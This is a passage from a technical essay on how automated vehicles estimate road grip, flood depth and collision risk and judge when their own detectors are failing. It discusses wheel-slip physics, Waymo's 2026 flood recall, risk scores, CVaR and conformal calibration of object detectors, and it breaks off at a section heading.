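A camera can capture the road surface before the car reaches it. *Machine Learning Models for Road Surface and Friction Estimation using Front-Camera Images* (Roychowdhury, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) describes a two-step way to estimate grip from these images. A neural network first classified the surface as dry, wet, slushy, or covered in snow or ice, and was right 97% of the time. A set of rules then divided the lane ahead into 15 patches and rated the grip of each as high, medium or low, and was right 89% of the time. The second step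 is more useful because the planner needs an estimate of grip, but it was less accurate.

The network used the sky and surroundings as well as the road. The sky and surroundings are good clues on average, but they could mislead it where a crew has cleared the road between snowy verges, or where a shaded bend is still frozen on a sunny morning. A larger dataset from Tsinghua University, published in 2023, has about a million close-up images of the road surface and, unlike the 2018 classes, separates wet roads from those with standing water.

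Even a perfect classifier of road conditions would leave large uncertainty about grip. The friction coefficient of a wet road might be 0.7 with good tyres on rough asphalt and 0.3 with worn tyres on a polished surface. The stopping distance from 50 km/h is then anywhere between 21 and 40 m, although the label "wet" is correct in both cases. A car could cautiously assume the lowest plausible value, but it would then drive very slowly on every wet road.

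The method fails on black ice, a thin, clear layer that lets the dark asphalt show through and so has almost no colour or texture of its own. The refractive index, which determines how much light a surface reflects, is 1.31 for ice and 1.33 for water. Seen from directly above, ice reflects 1.8% of the light and water 2.0%. An ordinary camera cannot reliably tell them apart by such a small difference, so the network will tend to label both as "wet". The car may then assume a μ of 0.5 when the true value is 0.1.

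A sensor that compares several infrared wavelengths can distinguish ice from water, because water absorbs most strongly at about 1.45 micrometres and ice at slightly longer wavelengths. Such sensors exist for road-maintenance vehicles, but they usually measure one small spot near the vehicle, which gives a car at 50 km/h hardly any warning.

### Measuring grip from wheel slip

A car can measure grip more directly through its tyres. A braked wheel turns slightly more slowly than a freely rolling wheel would at the same car speed, and the relative difference is called *slip*. At a given braking force, a tyre slips more on a slippery road. The car already measures the speed of each wheel, and it can estimate the braking force from the brake pressure or how quickly it slows down.

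The difficulty is that a tyre behaves almost identically on all surfaces until it uses a good part of the available grip. The brush model, a standard simplified description of a tyre as a row of flexible bristles, gives these values for a tyre of typical stiffness:

| Braking | Slip at μ = 0.8 | Slip at μ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle (1 m/s²) | 0.35% | 0.38% |
| Firm (2.5 m/s²) | 0.94% | 1.35% |

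With gentle braking, wheel slip differs by only 0.03 percentage points between a dry road and packed snow. A tenth of a millimetre change in tyre radius alters the measured slip by the same amount, and tyres change by more than that as they warm up. With firm braking, the difference is large enough to use. If the car can measure slip to within 0.1 percentage points, it can place the friction coefficient, μ, between about 0.28 and 0.33 on the snow, which is far more precise than a camera's label. On the dry road, the same measurement would show only that μ is at least about 0.5.

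The accuracy of estimating grip from wheel slip depends on how the car is being driven. The method works well during hard braking or fast cornering but provides almost no information about grip while the car cruises at a constant speed. It also measures only the road under the tyres, so a car braking firmly on dry asphalt can't use it to detect ice on a bridge 50 m ahead.

A sensible system would combine camera labels with grip measurements from the tyres. The camera labels a patch of road ahead, the tyres cross it a second or two later, and any braking there checks the label. If a road labelled "wet" turns out to have a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.3, the software can apply the lower value to other stretches that look the same. This corrects for worn tyres and polished asphalt. It does not help with the first patch of black ice, because the road before it was labelled correctly and gave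 the software no error to correct.

### Water of unknown depth

Water reduces grip in two ways. At speed, a tyre may ride up on water it cannot push aside, which is called aquaplaning. A rule of thumb from NASA's work on aircraft tyres in the 1960s puts the onset at about 95 km/h for a tyre pressure of 2.3 bar, although a worn car tyre in deep water can lose contact sooner. In a flood, buoyancy takes weight off the tyres. For a 2-tonne car that is 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, with its underside 15 cm above the road, each centimetre of water above the underside supports about 80 kg until water leaks in. At a depth of 30 cm, the tyres have lost 60% of their load and therefore 60% of their grip, and a current can push the car sideways, while at about 40 cm the car floats.

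The depth of standing water is hard to see from a distance for the same reason that a flooded pothole is. A camera 1.4 m above the road views water 30 m ahead at an angle of less than 3 degrees to the surface. At that angle the water reflects about three-quarters of the light, so the image shows mostly sky and buildings. Calm water also reflects most lidar pulses away from the sensor. People judge the depth from other clues, such as a submerged kerb or how far the water comes up the wheels of other cars. A vehicle with a precise map of road heights could in principle do better by finding the water's edge and subtracting the height of the road under the water from the height at the edge.

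### Robotaxis in flooded streets

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, drove into a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. Salado Creek swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). Another empty Waymo had to be rescued from high water in the same city on 4 April.

Better water detection alone would not have kept the Waymo car out of the creek. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The recall covers all 3,791 of the company's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems capable of driverless operation, because on faster roads the car may slow down for such water without stopping. The report leaves the cause blank, so it is unclear whether the software underestimated the depth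 or its rules allowed it to drive slowly through water of uncertain depth.

From the day of the incident, Waymo's interim remedy used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude additional times and places with a raised risk of flooding. In ISO's terms, this restricted the operating conditions so that the trigger would arise less often, but it did not change how the car judges water. NHTSA noted in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, that the final remedy was still under development, and told Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

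Nine days after that letter, on 20 May, the interim remedy failed to keep an empty Waymo out of floodwater in Atlanta. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that the car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning and before Waymo's own triggers had taken effect. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (AJC), told the newspaper that the Waymo she was riding in got stuck three times. It pulled into a flooded car park, drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and then chose the deeper of two lanes under a bridge while cars in the other lane were getting through. Twice a Waymo agent had to reverse it out. A restriction based on weather alerts also cannot protect against flooding without bad weather, such as from a burst water main. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question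 about such flooding, according to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026).

*Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company had suspended service in those cities by 25 May. *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (CultureMap San Antonio, 2026) reports that service resumed there in September with faster weather alerts and software that the company says is better at detecting and navigating around flood water. On 18 November, several robotaxis in San Francisco could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams. Waymo paused service there too, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026).

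Robotaxis have also been too cautious. In early May, one blocked a street in Austin, apparently because of water on the road, while witnesses saw human drivers pass without trouble in the next lane, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. A car that can detect water but can't measure its depth will sometimes stop for shallow water or drive into deep water. Stopping is normally the safer error, but a row of stopped robotaxis can block an ambulance or leave passengers sitting in rising water.

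### Information from beyond the car

Roadside weather stations can provide measurements that the car's sensors can't. Many measure the temperature of the road surface as well as air temperature, humidity and rain. Suppose that one wet-looking bridge in 100 is covered in black ice. If the camera labels ice and water as "wet" equally often, its label leaves the odds of ice at about 1 to 100. A nearby station then reports a road temperature of −1 °C, which is, say, 30 times as common on icy bridges as on wet ones. The odds rise to 30 to 100, a probability of 23%, which gives the car a good reason to slow down before it reaches the bridge.

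Road weather stations are often tens of kilometres apart, and a bridge or a shaded bend can freeze while the road at the station stays wet. Other vehicles can fill some of the gaps. Volvo began sharing slippery-road warnings between its cars in Sweden and Norway in 2016 and extended the service across Europe in 2019. A car can detect a loss of grip only once its wheels are on the slippery stretch, but it then sends the position to a central server, which warns other cars as they approach.

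Grip reports from other cars go out of date quickly, because ice can melt or a gritting lorry can pass within the hour. They also depend on the tyres of the car that sent them, since winter tyres may grip where summer tyres slide. A missing report may mean that the road is fine, or that no equipped car has braked there since it froze.

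## How detections are combined into a rating of road risk

By this stage the software has a box around the pedestrian, a forecast of her path, an estimate of grip and some measure of the weather. The planner has to use these to choose a single speed, so some systems calculate a physical quantity, such as the seconds left before a collision, while others produce a score from 0 to 100 or a label such as "critical". Developers can check such a rating against human opinion, near misses or crashes, but a rating that agrees with one may disagree with the others.

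### Time to collision and the grip needed to avoid it

Time to collision (TTC) is the gap between the car and an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car travelling at 50 km/h has a TTC of 2.2 seconds to a pedestrian standing in its lane 30 m ahead. *Towards Risk Estimation in Automated Vehicles Using Fuzzy Logic* (González, Martí and colleagues, 2018) treats a TTC below 1.5 seconds as critical and one above 4 seconds as generally safe.

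Anih, Kolekar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deriving Environmental Risk Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles From Simulated Trips* that time to collision (TTC) fails when two vehicles travel at the same speed. If a car is 5 m behind a lorry and both are moving at 50 km/h, the TTC is infinite, although the car would hit the lorry almost at once if the lorry braked hard. Time headway, which is the gap divided by the car's own speed, is 0.36 seconds in this case, which shows that the car is much too close.

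Neither measure takes account of the road surface. With the same half-second delay as in the earlier stopping distances, the car has 23 m left to brake for the pedestrian and must slow down at 4.2 m/s² to stop in time. Whether it can do so depends on the friction coefficient, μ:

| Surface | Hardest possible braking | Share of grip needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt (μ = 0.8) | 7.8 m/s² | 53% |
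| Wet asphalt (μ = 0.5) | 4.9 m/s² | 85% |
| Packed snow (μ = 0.3) | 2.9 m/s² | 142% |

The time to collision (TTC) is 2.2 seconds on all three surfaces, but on snow the car hits the pedestrian at about 27 km/h, as in the earlier braking example. If she is still at the kerb, the software can include the probability that she steps out. A 20% chance that she steps out now means roughly a 20% chance of a 27 km/h collision on snow, and almost no chance of a collision on wet asphalt. This risk estimate needs no invented scale, but it needs a good value for every input, including the friction coefficient μ.

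Crashes would be the best test of risk measures such as time to collision (TTC), but they are rare. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, published in 2006, recorded ordinary American drivers over about two million miles and analysed 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes, about 11 times as many. However, researchers often find near-crashes by searching recordings for hard braking and short TTCs, so testing TTC against them is partly circular.

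### Fuzzy rules

Fuzzy logic lets engineers write rules in words and apply them to measurements that fall between categories. González and colleagues used three inputs: TTC, the weather and how distracted the driver is. Weather and distraction are scored from 0 (ideal) to 1 (worst). Each input can be low, medium or high, and can belong partly to two categories at once. A TTC is fully "low" at 1 second and not at all "low" at 2.5 seconds, so 1.75 seconds is half "low".

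The rules then assign one of five levels: safe, low warning, warning, low critical or critical. A low TTC is always rated critical. With a medium TTC and good weather, the rating is low warning if the driver is attentive and low critical if the driver is moderately distracted. When several rules partly apply, the system blends their results into a single number between 0 and 1, so the rating changes smoothly as the gap closes.

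González and colleagues tested the rules in one simulated scene, where a car followed a slower one through a roundabout and eventually hit it. They ran the scene with three weather values and five levels of distraction. The rating rose sharply when the gap shrank to less than a metre, and again before the collision. But the cars sent each other their exact positions and speeds, so the system did not have to detect anything. The weather and distraction values had no effect on how the cars drove. The test therefore shows that the rules work as written, but not whether rain or distraction should raise the rating by the amount the rules specify.

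One of the rules would be dangerous in fog. It gives only a low warning when the time to collision (TTC) is high and the driver is attentive, even in the worst weather. If fog hides a stopped lorry, the software may treat the missing measurement as a large gap and keep the warning low.

### A score from the vehicle's camera

Chia (2025), in *Real-time Recursive Risk Assessment For Autonomous Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, describes a score that uses real camera images and the car's own movements. One neural network detects people and vehicles, while another divides the image into road, left pavement and right pavement. The software then splits these areas into rows 5 m deep and gives each detected person or vehicle a hazard value:

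hazard value = place weight × closeness

The place weight is 10 on the road and 8 on the pavement. Closeness is 1.0 in the nearest row of road and falls by 0.1 with each row. A pedestrian on the road directly in front of the car scores 10, and one on the pavement in the seventh row scores 2.4. The software averages the scores for pedestrians and vehicles separately, then takes the mean of the two averages as the combined hazard, H.

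The control figure C measures how strongly the car is being driven. The brake, throttle, steering and speed readings each run from 0 to 1, and C is their sum multiplied by 10/3. The final score is H × C and ranges from 0 to 100. Chia calls scores below 10 low and scores above 20 high.

In one scene, the car turned a corner and met a pedestrian crossing right in front of it, with another vehicle 45 m away. The hazard values were 10 for the pedestrian and 2 for the vehicle, so H was 6. The car was braking hard at 5 km/h, which made C about 4.2, and the score was 25. Chia recommends braking earlier for that corner on later laps, because the score is meant to show where the car should drive differently.

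Chia tested the system on three laps of a polytechnic campus on a sunny afternoon. For nine selected scenes, the system's scores were compared with a "ground truth" calculated by the same formula, with the detection errors corrected by hand. Seven scores matched exactly and the other two were within 4%. Detection errors therefore changed the score little in these nine scenes, but the comparison didn't test whether a scene with a score of 50 is more dangerous than one with a score of 25.

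The thesis also reports that safer driving would cut the scores by 20% to 65%, but Chia calculated these reductions by entering values for gentler driving into the formula. In one case, an oncoming car passed close to the test car, which was travelling at 21 km/h. Releasing the throttle cut the calculated score from 22 to 9, even with the speed unchanged. Braking fully at that speed would have raised it to 24, because hard braking counts in the formula as a sign of badly managed risk. This penalty may be useful for reviewing a lap, but a planner designed to minimise the score could learn to avoid braking.

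### Blindness that looks like safety

A more serious fault is that the score falls when the detector misses someone. If the detector had missed the pedestrian at the corner, her hazard value would have been 0 instead of 10. H would have fallen from 6 to 1 and the score from 25 to 4, which counts as low risk. If there had also been no other vehicle in view, the score would have been zero.

This is a realistic concern, because the detector missed many objects. On 444 street images from the Cityscapes collection, it found 42% of the objects, or 57% after Chia mapped the detections onto the areas of road and pavement. On the first campus lap, 68% of scenes scored zero. Many of those scenes were probably empty, but the score does not show which. Chia suggests that, after checks on more routes, the car could drive faster where the score stays at zero over several laps. If a shadow hid the same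 crossing on every lap, the repeated zeros would wrongly support a higher speed.

Averaging can hide danger even when every detection is correct. Suppose four more people had been standing on the pavement 35 m beyond the pedestrian at the corner, each with a hazard value of 2.4. The pedestrian average would fall from 10 to 3.9 and the final score from 25 to 12, although she would be in the same danger. Using the highest hazard value instead of the average would avoid this, but it would not help when a pedestrian is missed. To account for missed pedestrians, the rating must also include how well the sensors can see.

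### The same number for unlike dangers

Multiplication can also give two very different situations nearly the same score. In one of Chia's worked examples, a car waiting behind another at a traffic light scores 15.0. On the campus, the test car scored 15.1 as it drove at 23 km/h, with the throttle almost fully open, towards a pedestrian walking in the road. The waiting car has a closer object in front of it but is stationary, and the product of hazard and control doesn't show that difference.

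Engineers have long had this problem with failure mode and effects analysis, a method for ranking possible faults in a design. In its traditional form, they rank severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the ranks to get a risk priority number. Chia set the bands for low, middle and high scores in a similar way. Suppose engineers apply the method to two road hazards:

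| Hazard | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black ice on a bridge | 9 | 2 | 10 | 180 |
| Pothole | 3 | 10 | 6 | 180 |

The products are equal, but the ice could kill somebody, while the pothole will probably just damage a tyre. The ranks show only order, so a severity of 9 does not mean three times the harm of a severity of 3. If the ice causes a €1 million crash once in 100,000 passages and the pothole causes €200 of damage once in 1,000, the expected losses per passage are €10 and €0.20 respectively. In 2019, American and German car-industry associations replaced the product in their joint handbook with a priority table that considers severity first.

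### Rating a road in advance

A car can also get a rating for a stretch of road before its sensors see it. Anih and colleagues developed one for insurers, who have few records of claims involving automated vehicles. The inputs include the number of lanes, curvature, junctions, traffic, pedestrians, weather and light. The output is a risk factor for each section of road, which adds three quantities: harsh acceleration or braking, the inverse of TTC and the inverse of time headway. The inverses are large when a collision is close. The three quantities have different units, but Anih and colleagues weighted them equally because their values fell in a similar range.

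Researchers trained a model on drives by two systems in the CARLA driving simulator. OpenPilot is a driver-assistance system that owners can fit to ordinary cars, and Pylot is a research system that the researchers class as Level 4. On road sections not used in its training, the model's mean squared error was about 25% lower for OpenPilot and 52% lower for Pylot than the error from always guessing the average risk. Junctions were the most important risk factor for both systems. Risk also rose with traffic flow, as it does in crash data for human drivers, but this similarity in trends does not show whether the model predicts crashes by automated vehicles.

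In the simulation, weather and light had no effect on the risk, which contradicts the measurements on real cameras and lidar. Anih and colleagues regard this as a limitation, because the simulated sensors may have been unrealistically good. The simulated pedestrians also crossed the road only at crossings. For OpenPilot, the researchers removed every road layout on which the system had crashed in clear daylight with no traffic, because they considered sharp corners to be outside its operating conditions. The ratings therefore leave out some of the roads where OpenPilot drives worst.

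Still, a route rating has an advantage over a camera score because it does not fall when the camera fails. A junction near a school remains a likely place for pedestrians even if glare hides them all. The car could use the rating as the starting odds of meeting a pedestrian and update them with its sensor data. Chia also tested a roadside camera that rates a corner or junction and sends the rating to approaching vehicles. It can detect people whom the car cannot yet see, but it can also miss people, as the car's own camera can.

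### Learning from human judgement

Developers can also train a model to predict how dangerous people think a scene looks. In *Predicting perceived risk of traffic scenes using computer vision*, de Winter, Hoogmoed and colleagues (2023) asked 1,378 people to rate dashboard-camera images from German roads. Individuals often disagreed, but the average rating for each image was very stable. When the researchers split the participants into two halves, the average ratings from each half had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is the maximum.

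A simple formula based on the number of people in the image and the average size of the boxes around road users had a correlation of 0.62 with the average human rating. Adding the car's speed raised this to 0.75, compared with 0.41 for a typical individual rater. Higher speed went with lower perceived risk, presumably because people drive fast on wide, empty roads. The formula is useful for predicting opinion, but it doesn't show that driving faster makes a road safer.

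Vision-language models take an image and a written instruction and reply in text, so a developer can ask one to rate the danger. In *Putting ChatGPT vision (GPT-4V) to the test*, Driessen, Dodou and colleagues (2024) did this with 210 of these traffic images, each rated by about 650 people. Repeating the question and varying its wording improved the agreement with human ratings. When combined with features from an object detector, the model's ratings reached a correlation of 0.83 with the human ratings. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, which may agree with people more closely.

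Other researchers ask models to explain the danger. *DRAMA* (Malla, Choi and colleagues, 2023) contains 17,785 short driving scenes from Tokyo, in which annotators marked an important object and explained why it posed a risk. Researchers can score a model's description by how much its wording overlaps with the annotator's. This is a poor test of safety, because "a pedestrian is crossing from the left" and "a pedestrian is crossing from the right" share almost every word.

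Human ratings are most useful for context that a list of bounding boxes leaves out, such as a ball rolling into the road. But people rating a photograph also miss what the camera can't capture, such as black ice or a child behind a van. A model that agreed with them perfectly would repeat their mistakes, so high agreement does not show that it can predict near misses or crashes.

### The worst few per cent of cases

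An average loss can look acceptable even when a rare outcome would be disastrous. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss in only the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. In *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Kamale and colleagues (2023) use CVaR to decide how a car should respond to a traffic sign it cannot read clearly. They point out that misreading a 30 mph limit as a stop sign is more dangerous than misreading it as a 15 mph limit.

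Suppose the software gives a blurred sign a 96% probability of being a speed limit and a 4% probability of being a stop sign. The car can drive on or slow down. With invented costs, the choice looks like this:

| Action | Cost if it is a speed limit | Cost if it is a stop sign | Average cost | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | €0 | €20,000 | €800 | €8,000 |
| Slow down | €1,000 | €3,000 | €1,080 | €1,800 |

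If the car drives on, the worst 10% of cases consists of the 4% in which it runs a stop sign and another 6% with no loss. The CVaR is therefore (0.04 × €20,000 + 0.06 × €0) / 0.10, or €8,000. Driving on has the lower average loss, but slowing down has the lower CVaR. A related measure, value at risk, gives only the loss at the edge of the worst 10%. For driving on, this is zero, so value at risk does not reflect the 4% chance of running a stop sign.

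Liu and colleagues calculated conditional value at risk (CVaR) for ten types of German traffic sign, using a table of costs such as fines and vehicle damage. They simulated an approaching car by making the images gradually sharper and less noisy. They averaged each reading's CVaR over time, giving recent images more weight, and the car accepted a reading only when this average fell below €10,000. When the image was poor, the lowest-risk reading was often "construction", because the car responds to that sign by slowing down and driving carefully.

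In simulation, choosing the reading with the lowest CVaR improved the share of correct actions by nearly 20% compared with choosing the most probable sign. An action counted as correct if it matched the true sign, so this result doesn't measure whether the car avoided a crash. Setting a stricter limit on acceptable risk makes the car wait longer before it decides, which leaves it less time to act.

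The size of the tail matters too. If one passage in a million ends in a death and all the others cause no loss, the CVaR for the worst 10% is ten times the average, so it ranks two such roads in the same order as the average does. CVaR changes the decision in the sign example because slowing down causes a small loss in almost every case, and the tail leaves out most of those cases. Liu and colleagues' method also depends on the network's probabilities. If the network gives a stop sign a probability of zero, the €20,000 loss disappears from both the average and the tail.

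## Whether the system can tell when its own perception is failing

When the detector misses a pedestrian, it produces no box or score, so a risk rating built on detections treats the crossing as empty. The software can check a false alarm, such as a box drawn around a reflection, by looking for a lidar echo at the same spot or comparing the next image. But a miss, as Taylor and colleagues put it, "leaves no trace at run time" (while the car is driving). To slow down or hand over control in time, the vehicle needs indirect evidence that its detector is probably missing things.

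### Noise in the data and gaps in the model

A detector can be uncertain for two reasons. Fog may leave so little contrast that a grey patch in the image could be a person or a post. Statisticians call this *aleatoric* uncertainty, and more training does not remove it, although a better sensor or a shorter distance does. Or the image may be sharp but show something missing from the training data, such as a person in black with reflective strips. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which more training data would reduce.

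Slowing down helps in fog because the car then has more time to respond as the contrast improves, but it may not help with a gap in the model, which can persist at any distance.

A single score doesn't distinguish an ambiguous object from an unfamiliar one. A score of 0.5 can mean that half of the similar grey patches in the training images were people. It can also come from an object unlike anything in the training images, for which the score could as easily have been 0.02 or 0.98.

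An *ensemble* can partly separate them. Developers train several networks on the same images from different random starting points and compare their scores. The uncertainty of a score p, in bits, is

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 at p = 0.5 and close to 0 when p is near 0 or 1. The total uncertainty is H of the average score. The average of the networks' individual H values estimates the noise, and the rest of the total estimates the gap in the model. With invented scores from four networks:

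| Scores | Total | Noise | Gap in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

The last row could be an empty road, or a pedestrian whom all four networks miss because they learned from the same images. The ensemble's estimated uncertainty is close to zero in both cases. Its uncertainty estimates can also be badly off for objects it finds. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2024 test on everyday photographs in which an ensemble's ranges for the position of a box contained the true box 21% of the time, against a target of 90%. The ensemble also needs four times the computing of a single network.

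### Calibration error

A detector is well calibrated if 80% of its boxes with a confidence of 0.8 are right. To measure this, researchers sort the boxes into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with the share of its boxes that are right. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of boxes in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

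Here N is the total number of boxes, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc is the share of those that are right, and conf is their average confidence.

The ten boxes from the earlier precision and recall example show how this works with two bins. Eight boxes score above 0.5. Their average score is 0.795 and seven of them (0.875) are right, so the gap is 0.08. The other two average 0.37 and one of them (0.5) is right, so the gap is 0.13. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.13, or 0.09. The sum leaves out the two pedestrians the detector missed, so the ECE would still be 0.09 if it had missed 200.

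Mahin and colleagues calculated the ECE of their five detectors, which they had trained only on clear days. For comparison, the last row repeats the share of people that YOLO11m missed:

| | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
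| Faster R-CNN | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| DETR | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| *People missed by YOLO11m* | 45% | 55% | 58% | 53% | 64% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a detector's confidence and the share of its boxes that are right. DETR's ECE at night was 58 percentage points, so nobody should read its scores as probabilities. The YOLO detectors stayed below 3 points in every condition, and Mahin and colleagues conclude that the YOLO detectors' confidence is more reliable in bad weather. But all three had a lower ECE in every bad condition than in clear weather. YOLO11m's ECE fell by a third at night even though it missed far more people, so a planner that used ECE as a warning sign would have rated the night safer than the day.

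Weak boxes can also lower the ECE without making the other boxes' scores any more accurate. Suppose 100 boxes have scores that are off by 0.15, and the detector also outputs 900 boxes with scores near 0.01, almost all of them wrong. Those 900 are almost perfectly calibrated, so the ECE falls to about 0.015. Mahin and colleagues do not state the lowest score they counted, so part of the difference between the YOLO detectors and the other two could come from how many weak boxes each outputs.

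Other tests confirm that most errors under a domain shift can be misses. In a 2023 test cited by Taylor and colleagues, a version of Faster R-CNN missed 58% of the objects in a new set of driving images, while only 13% of the boxes it drew were wrong. Software can correct the confidence scores afterwards by replacing each one with the share of boxes that were right at that score. A 2024 study, also cited by Taylor and colleagues, used this method to cut a related measure of calibration error from 18.5 to 10.0 on artificially foggy images, but the fog still made the boxes less accurate.

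### Setting a threshold from the misses

Developers can instead count misses directly on labelled images and choose the confidence threshold to keep them below a limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, showed how to do this with a mathematical guarantee. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, applied the method to object detectors, and Taylor and colleagues then applied it separately to each type of weather. It has four steps:

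1. Choose a miss budget α, such as 20%.
2. Collect n labelled images in one weather condition, none of them from the detector's training set.
3. For each possible threshold τ, find the fraction of objects that the detector misses in each image, and average these fractions over the n images to get R(τ).
4. Use the highest threshold for which n/(n + 1) · R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The term 1/(n + 1) accounts for the next image the car records by assuming that the detector will miss everything in it. With 100 calibration images and a 20% budget, the detector's miss rate on those images can be at most 19.2%. This limit falls to 11.1% with nine images and to zero with four.

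Suppose the next image were labelled too, and the threshold were the highest that kept the average miss fraction over all n + 1 images within α. If nothing distinguishes the next image from the others, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected miss fraction equals that average. The rule in step 4 uses the worst possible miss fraction for the next image, so it never picks a higher threshold than this one. Lowering the threshold never increases misses, so the expected miss fraction under the rule is also at most α.

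This is a bound on an average over both the calibration data and the new image, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies, so a single calibration can still allow too many misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues repeated their calibration 1,000 times on medical images of polyps, with the limit set at 10%. The average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so nearly half of the runs probably exceeded 10%. A manufacturer that calibrates once would not know whether its own miss rate was above the limit.

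The budget also covers all object classes together. If every image showed nine cars and one pedestrian, a detector could miss every pedestrian and still miss only 10% of objects, half of a 20% budget. A manufacturer could set a separate budget for people, but would need enough labelled examples of them in each weather condition.

The guarantee can also hold for a poor detector. Andéol and colleagues also enlarge the boxes until they cover the true objects often enough. Taylor and colleagues found that the published code most likely misplaces YOLO's boxes when it processes images of different sizes together. In one setting, the original paper reports stretching the boxes by a factor of 4.5, but processing the images one at a time required a factor of only 1.24. Both runs were close to the 5% budget for this step, so checking the budget would not have revealed the likely bug.

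### The price in false alarms

Taylor and colleagues tested the thresholds on images they had not used for calibration, always with a 20% miss budget:

| Test images | Threshold set on | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, each weather condition | The same condition | 18.8% to 19.4% | 1.6 to 6.2 |
| DAWN, fog | All weather together | 25.1% | – |
| BDD100K, night | Clear days | 28% to 36% | – |
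| BDD100K, night | The same night condition | Within 20% | 43 to 117 |

The DAWN result is encouraging because the budget held in fog, rain, snow and sand. A single threshold for all four conditions, however, broke the budget in fog in 98% of 200 random splits of the images.

The guarantee held at night, but at ten images a second, meeting it would produce 430 to 1,170 false alarms a second. Tracking would remove those that last for only one image, but those caused by reflections and lamp posts would persist. There are so many false alarms partly because the detector misses 11% to 18% of objects even at the lowest threshold, so to miss no more than 20% in total, the system has to accept nearly every low-confidence detection. If the allowed miss rate is lower than the share missed at the lowest threshold, no threshold can meet it.

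The car must also select the right threshold for the weather. Taylor and colleagues tried to recognise the weather from the camera image alone, but their estimators did not isolate fog. Fog is the only DAWN condition in which they report that a shared threshold exceeded the budget.

### Choosing how many false alarms a miss is worth

Taylor and colleagues therefore propose that the developer first choose a price, λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. Suppose a box has a probability p of showing a real object. Keeping it produces a false alarm with probability 1 − p, at a cost of 1. Dropping it produces a miss with probability p, at a cost of λ. Keeping the box is the cheaper choice if

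1 − p ≤ λp, which means 1 ≤ p + λp, and so p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

If a miss is as bad as λ false alarms, the system should keep boxes that are at least 50% likely to contain a real object when λ = 1. This threshold falls to 25% for λ = 3, 9.1% for λ = 10 and 1% for λ = 100. If a box has a 15% chance of being a pedestrian, the system should drop it at λ = 3, because the expected loss is 0.45 for dropping it and 0.85 for keeping it. At λ = 10, the expected loss from dropping it rises to 1.5, so the system should keep it.

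The rule also shows how common scores trade false alarms against misses. Taylor and colleagues calculate that tuning a detector for the best F1 score in effect means accepting only about 1.8 false alarms per avoided miss. The F2 score, which gives more weight to recall, corresponds to about 6.2. Both seem too low if the missed object could be a pedestrian.

The rule works only if p is calibrated. To estimate p, Taylor and colleagues trained a model made of many small decision trees on 21,831 BDD100K images. Its inputs include each box's score, size and position, its overlap with stronger boxes, and some of the detector's internal signals. On other BDD100K images, its calibration error was 0.11 percentage points. But in DAWN's fog images, 17% of the boxes with p near the 9.1% limit were real. Because the model understated these probabilities, the rule would discard some boxes worth keeping,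 in weather where misses are already more common.

The preprint reports tests of the thresholds for each weather condition, the calibration of p and several design choices. Adding the detector's internal signals cut the total cost by 2.8% on BDD100K and hardly changed it on DAWN. The full comparison of the new rule with a single threshold and a correction for fog are still planned. Applying conformal risk control to λ is also still planned, so the rule does not yet limit misses.

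In one of the completed tests, once λ is fixed, choosing a separate threshold for each weather condition changes the total cost by only −2% to +3%. This is compatible with the DAWN result, which holds the miss budget fixed instead of λ. A fixed miss budget forces the system to seek extra detections at night however many false alarms they bring, while a fixed λ lets it stop when they bring too many, so more people go undetected. A developer who fixes λ therefore needs another response to the extra misses, such as making the vehicle drive more slowly. λ is also the same for a parked car 80 m away and a person in front of the bumper, and no choice of λ can recover an object for which the detector drew no box.

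### Why persistent weather breaks the guarantee

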